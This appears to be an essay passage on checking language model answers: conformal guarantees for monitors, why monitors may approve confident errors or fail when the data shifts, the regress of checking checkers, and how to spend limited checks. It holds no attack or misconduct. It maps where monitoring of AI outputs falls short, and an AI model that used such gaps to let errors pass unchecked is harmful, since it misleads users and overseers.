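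The guarantee holds whatever the monitor reads and however good it is. It limits the share of false answers that the monitor approves, but doesn't limit the share of approved answers that are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false, the limit is 5%, and the monitor's scores are random. The monitor will approve about 5 of the false answers and 45 of the 900 true ones. Of the approved answers, 10% are false, the same share as before the check, and the user has lost 855 true answers.

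The guarantee also averages over all kinds of error. If confident errors make up 5% of a model's false answers, the monitor could approve every one of them and still stay within the limit. The guarantee also requires the labelled answers to resemble the ones the monitor will check. If the designer collected them from science questions and users ask about mayors, the monitor may approve most of the out-of-date answers because the model assigned them high confidence. Other conformal methods produce a list of possible answers that includes the right one with, say, 95% probability, and they too need labelled data that resemble the cases in use.

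### Who checks the checkers

Outside checks are sometimes wrong too, so each one seems to need a further check, without end. Some of the answer keys that Ansari and colleagues re-examined were wrong. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two of their problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so their grading key accepts the different conventions the agents chose.

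Outside checks are useful despite this regress, because a check only has to add information and need not be infallible. The checker was only 90% accurate, but it cut the error rate from 7% to 0.8%. Two fallible sources can also improve each other. When a model and an answer key disagree, experts have a reason to repeat the calculation, even if they don't yet know which is wrong. Auditors should also recheck some of the cases where the two agree, because both may have the same wrong answer.

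Checking does have to stop somewhere. Calculating the benefit of the 90% checker requires knowing its accuracy, and measuring that takes labelled answers from yet another source. Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from verdicts without labels how often two checkers are consistently wrong together. People eventually rely on a register, instrument or calculation that they have not checked further. They can still prefer sources that obtain their information in different ways, because a single mistake is then less likely to affect all of them.

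### When a model should look for help

Internal detectors had trouble with false associations in experiments by Cheang and colleagues, which supports the view that outside verification is indispensable. A better detector might catch more of those errors, but none could replace outside evidence about facts that changed after training or falsehoods that appear throughout the training text.

Yona and colleagues describe search as solving a storage problem but creating a control problem. A model that can search no longer has to hold every fact, but it has to decide when its own knowledge is enough, when to stop searching, and whether to believe a page that contradicts what it has learned. They cite evidence that current search agents look things up far more often than necessary. This doesn't show up in tests that score only the final answer, because a model can do well on them by searching every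 time. If a model cannot use its own uncertainty to decide when to search, the software around it has to decide by fixed rules, for example based on the type of question.

These two views conflict only if self-monitoring alone decides when to check, because confident errors would then go unchecked. The fixed rules that Yona and colleagues hope to replace, such as "always look up who currently holds an office", have the advantage of working however confident the model is.

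A limited number of checks is best split between the answers a model is unsure of and a random sample of those it is sure of. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It is unsure of 250, of which 80 are false, and sure of 750, of which 20 are false. Someone who can check 350 answers would catch 35 errors on average by choosing at random. Checking all 250 unsure answers and a random 100 of the others would catch about 83 on average, so using the model's own uncertainty to choose what to check more than doubles the number of errors caught.

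The 100 checks on confident answers would find only two or three errors, but they are the only way to estimate how many remain. If the estimate is close to the true figure of 20 errors in 750 answers, checking every confident answer is worthwhile when catching one error justifies more than about 38 checks, as it probably does for drug doses but not for pub quiz answers.
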